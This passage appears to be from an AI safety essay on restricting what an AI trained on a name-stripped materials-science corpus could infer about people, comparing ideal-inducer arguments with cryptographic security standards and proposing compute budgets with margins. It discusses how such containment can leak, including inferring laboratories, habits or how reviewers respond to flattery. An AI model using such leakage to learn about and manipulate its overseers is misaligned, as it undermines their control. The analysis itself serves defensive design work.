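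Proving that the ideal inducer could not infer a fact from its data is very hard, because one would have to show that the data and the fact share too little information, and nobody can calculate how much they share. Compressing a corpus proves that a description of a certain length exists, but it cannot rule out a shorter one. Suppose the best available compressor reduces a corpus to 1,000,000 bits, or to 999,400 bits when it is also given a psychology textbook. The textbook seems to save 600 bits. A better compressor might need 990,000 bits without the textbook and 989,990 with it, which would cut the estimate to 10 bits. Another might exploit the textbook in a way the first did not, and raise the estimate to 50,000 bits.

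Developers can sometimes guarantee that a reasoner can't infer a fact, instead of measuring whether it can. If they replace a name with a number from a fair random source and keep no record of which number replaced which name, the number contains no information about the name. But this guarantee covers only the parts of the data they randomize.

### The forecast argument

The alarming argument is shorter:

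1. From the training data and its starting information, the ideal inducer could infer a certain fact about people.
2. A superintelligence can infer whatever the ideal inducer can.
3. Therefore a superintelligence trained on the data would infer the fact.

A large data set doesn't establish the first premise, though people often accept it on that basis. As titotal argues in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, observations have to be fit for the purpose, and no amount of intelligence makes up for ones that are not. Writing a program that extracts the fact would prove the premise, but it would also prove that a real system can extract it, so the ideal inducer would add nothing to the argument.

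The second premise is false as stated if modern encryption is as strong as cryptographers believe. If developers encrypt the authors' names and destroy the key, an ideal inducer can still recover the names, but a superintelligence running on a physically possible computer cannot, even if it is far better than us at everything else.

To repair the argument, we have to add premises about computation:

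1. Some procedure infers the fact from the data and starting information in at most $T$ steps.
2. The system can spend at least $T$ steps on it.
3. The system, or the process that trains it, can find the procedure with the computation available.
4. Its training or its task gives it a reason to use the procedure.

These premises do imply that the system would probably infer the fact, and none of them refers to the ideal inducer. Finding the procedure can take far more computation than running it. If the procedure is 200 bits long and takes a trillion steps, a blind Levin search for it would take about $10^{72}$ steps. A system that can find it in pieces, or already knows something similar, might need very few.

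Yudkowsky gives a reason to set $T$ high. In *That Alien Message*, he complains that when people hear that something is bounded, they assume the bound is modest. A supernova's power is bounded, he notes, but a flame-retardant suit won't protect anyone from it. He also says he doesn't trust his own ability to set limits on a superintelligence. His argument doesn't support the original second premise, though, which requires an infinite budget and which he himself would bet against.

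### How cryptographers handle the same choice

Cryptographers also have to decide how powerful a reasoner to guard against, and they have two standards. Claude Shannon set out the stricter one in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). A cipher has *perfect secrecy* if seeing the encrypted message $C$ does not change the probability of any possible message $M$:

$$\Pr(M=m \mid C=c)=\Pr(M=m)$$

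Suppose the message is a single bit recording whether a certain engineer accepts gifts from suppliers, and that 10% of engineers do. The sender flips a coin and reverses the bit if the coin lands heads. An eavesdropper who sees "yes" knows that it came either from a true yes and tails, with probability 0.05, or from a true no and heads, with probability 0.45. The chance that the engineer accepts gifts is 0.05 out of 0.50, which is still 10%. An unlimited computer doesn't help, because the encrypted bit and the message share no information. To protect a long message this way, the sender needs a fresh random bit for every bit of the message.

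Practical ciphers use one short key for many messages, so they cannot be secure against a reasoner with unlimited computation. By Shannon's theory, a few dozen letters of encrypted English are typically enough to determine a 128-bit key, and an ideal inducer would find it. Cryptographers rely instead on *computational security*. The textbook *Cryptography* defines a system as secure in this sense if the best algorithm for breaking it needs at least $N$ operations, for some specified, very large $N$, and adds that nobody can prove this for any known practical system. Cryptographers therefore state their assumptions, publish their ciphers for others to attack, and leave a safety margin. Trying all 128-bit keys takes about $3.4\times10^{38}$ attempts, so an attacker who could make $10^{30}$ attempts would have roughly one chance in 340 million of finding the key.

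The comparison with ciphers is useful, but technical data differ from encrypted messages in ways that mostly hurt the developers.

- Nobody designed the data to hide anything. A nearly correct guess at a cipher's key is useless, whereas finding one trace of people in a corpus can make the next easier to find. Shannon's theory leaves out concealment methods such as invisible ink, which are closer to what a filtered corpus offers.
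- A cipher has a friendly reader with the key and a hostile one without it. In a restricted design, the system that has to understand the chemistry is also the one that should not learn about the chemists.
- A cryptographer can double the attacker's work by adding one bit to the key, at almost no cost. Developers of a restricted AI have nothing like a key length. They can remove more material, but each removal may make the system less useful.

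A restricted AI runs on its developers' computers, so they know how much computation it has used, as long as it can't get time on any others. This gives them an advantage over the sender of an encrypted message, which a spy can copy and attack for decades on computers the sender knows nothing about.

### Three assumptions a designer could make

Developers could assume an unlimited reasoner, a reasoner with a stated computation budget plus a safety margin, or one no better than existing systems. Under the last assumption, they would train existing systems on the corpus and test what they had learned. *Clever Materials* (Jablonka, 2026) calls for similar routine tests on chemistry data sets, because models may predict a material's properties by recognizing who made it. The method also applies here, although the paper is not about AI safety.

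| Assumed reasoner | What passing would certify | How it errs | Who argues for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | No system can infer the fact from this information, whatever its algorithm | Rejects data that no feasible system could exploit; nobody can calculate the shared information | Ebtekar and colleagues, as a baseline for foreseeing risks |
| Budget and margin | No known method infers the fact within the budget, even if methods improve by the stated factor | Fails if someone finds a much better method | Cryptographers, for ciphers |
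| Present systems | The systems tested did not infer the fact | Passes data that the next system could exploit | Jablonka, for checking chemistry models |

Ebtekar and colleagues propose the unlimited reasoner as a fixed reference point for studying how real systems fall short, not as a test for deciding what may enter the training data. Finzi and colleagues' time-bounded entropy and epiplexity are early steps toward measures of information suited to a reasoner with limited compute.

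If a present system can extract a fact from the corpus, later systems can too. But the next model may also extract facts that present systems miss, as scores on unfamiliar games have recently risen from under 1% to over 60% in six months. Developers can therefore use tests on present systems to reject a corpus, but they need a budget with a margin to approve one.

### A corpus of materials science without names or prose

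Suppose developers want an AI that designs batteries and superconductors. They reduce every paper in the field to a record of what the chemists made, from what ingredients and under what conditions. *Text-mined dataset of solid-state syntheses with impurity phases using Large Language Model* contains 80,806 records of roughly this form. Each record also lists the source paper's DOI, a permanent identifier that anyone with a network connection can use to find the authors, so the developers would have to delete it. They should also replace the common names of materials with chemical formulas because, as Jablonka points out, some of the common names include the name of a laboratory. For example, the "UiO" in UiO-66 stands for the University of Oslo.

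The remaining numbers and formulas still reflect how chemists behave. Sun and David (2024), in *A critical reflection on attempts to machine-learn materials synthesis insights*, examined more than 67,000 recipes that Sun and others had extracted from papers. Among the recipes for materials made in solution, 7% of the chemical systems accounted for 80% of the entries. Sun and David attribute the gaps mainly to social and cultural habits in how chemists chose what to explore. They found that models trained on the recipes captured how chemists think about making materials, but offered little new guidance on how to make them.

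One example is YBCO, a well-known superconductor made of yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen. A one-page paper in 2001 claimed that using barium peroxide instead of barium carbonate could cut a student experiment from 12 hours to 4. Yet 80% of the 237 recipes in this chemical family, all from papers published after 2000, used barium carbonate. A reasoner that knew the chemistry could suspect that the chemists were following habit, though price or convenience might also explain the choice.

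*Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis* (2019) found a similar pattern in chemists' choice of amines, a family of nitrogen compounds. A few amines were very common and most were rare, in the proportions expected if chemists preferred those that others had already used. Unpublished laboratory records also showed bias in the acidity and quantities chemists tried.

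Jablonka measured how much such habits reveal. Using only chemical descriptions of the materials, ordinary models predicted the source paper's authors, journal and year well above chance in all five data sets. For one class of light-emitting molecules, they predicted authors from among the 1,000 most prolific with about 55% accuracy. Jablonka then tried to predict the materials' properties from these guesses alone. This failed for battery capacity. For solar cells, the guesses identified the most efficient tenth with 90.0% accuracy, compared with 89.9% for the chemical descriptions. But always answering "not in the top tenth" would also be right about 90% of the time, so these figures are weak evidence that the guesses predict efficiency. Jablonka acknowledges that the results depend heavily on the measure.

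The predictions of authorship don't have that problem, but they have others. Jablonka usually split the records at random, so a model may sometimes have recognized a near-copy of a record it had trained on. The models also learned from examples labelled with authors' names, and a restricted AI without those labels could at most group records that show similar habits. But Jablonka used a standard method with default settings, so a stronger system could probably extract more.

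Suppose the developers set a budget of $10^{30}$ operations, which would take a machine that performs $10^{18}$ a second about 32,000 years. They multiply this by a million to allow for better methods, so they reject any fact that a known method could infer in fewer than $10^{36}$ operations. The table gives the likely verdicts on four facts, which are judgements from the evidence above because nobody has run these tests on a restricted AI.

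| Fact about people | Unlimited reasoner | Budget and margin | Present systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which records probably come from the same laboratory | Rejects the corpus | Rejects it | Probably reject it |
| Chemists tend to reuse familiar ingredients | Rejects it | Rejects it | Probably reject it |
| The authors' names | Cannot approve it | Approves it if the names are really gone | Approve it |
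| How a reviewer responds to flattery | Cannot approve it | Undecided | Probably approve it |

Chemists' habit of using familiar ingredients is easy to learn. If chemistry alone implied a 50% chance that a YBCO recipe would use barium carbonate, knowing that 80% of recipes use it would let a predictor encode that choice across 237 recipes in about 66 fewer bits. Stating the preference takes only a few bits, so any system that learns to predict recipes would predict better by learning it.

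An ideal inducer with unlimited computation might find the authors' names by simulating the universe. A reasoner within the budget could not do this, because simulating even the evolution of life on Earth would take about $10^{46}$ times more operations than the budget allows, including its margin. There is no known way to infer surnames from furnace temperatures with less computation.

Flattery is the difficult case because nobody knows whether a system could infer the relevant fact by reasoning about social animals in general, or how much computation that would take. The budget rules out only the route of simulating human evolution. The developers can either treat the fact as inferable and plan their audits accordingly, or write down the assumption that it is not. If they saw only that present systems passed, they would not notice that they had this decision to make.

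The developers could also improve the corpus by using randomly chosen experiments. *Confessions of an Irrational Chemist*, a post about research on biased reaction data, reports that randomly chosen reactions were better training data than reactions chosen by people. Using them would remove much of the record of what chemists like to try, and the AI might learn more chemistry. Some traces would remain, such as which chemicals the laboratory could buy and how hot its furnace could get.

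### Can anyone set the budget?

The main objection to a compute budget is that nobody can foresee new algorithms. Lov Grover showed in 1996 that a quantum computer could find a 128-bit key in about $2^{64}$ steps instead of $2^{128}$. That is about $1.8\times10^{19}$ steps, well within a budget of $10^{30}$. Cryptographers can respond by using 256-bit keys, which brings the number of steps back up to $2^{128}$. But developers who discover after training a system that its corpus reveals more than they thought can only stop using the system and train another.

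A margin also shrinks as hardware and methods improve. If these improvements together made computation ten times more effective each year, a millionfold margin would last six years. Approval should therefore expire after a set period, and developers should review the approval whenever someone publishes a much faster method of inference.

Still, the budget doesn't have to be precise. Many facts either take very little computation to infer, like the chemists' habits, or depend on a simulation that exceeds the budget by dozens of orders of magnitude. Getting the budget wrong by a factor of a billion would not change whether the reasoner could infer either kind. The uncertainty matters most for shortcuts that nobody has thought of, and no choice of budget removes that risk.

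Assuming an unlimited reasoner means rejecting almost every useful data set, since even a library of formal proofs shows which theorems people thought worth proving. The assumption also doesn't help developers choose between imperfect options. It rules out the original papers, the stripped records and the random experiments alike, although a feasible system would learn far more about people from the papers than from the experiments.
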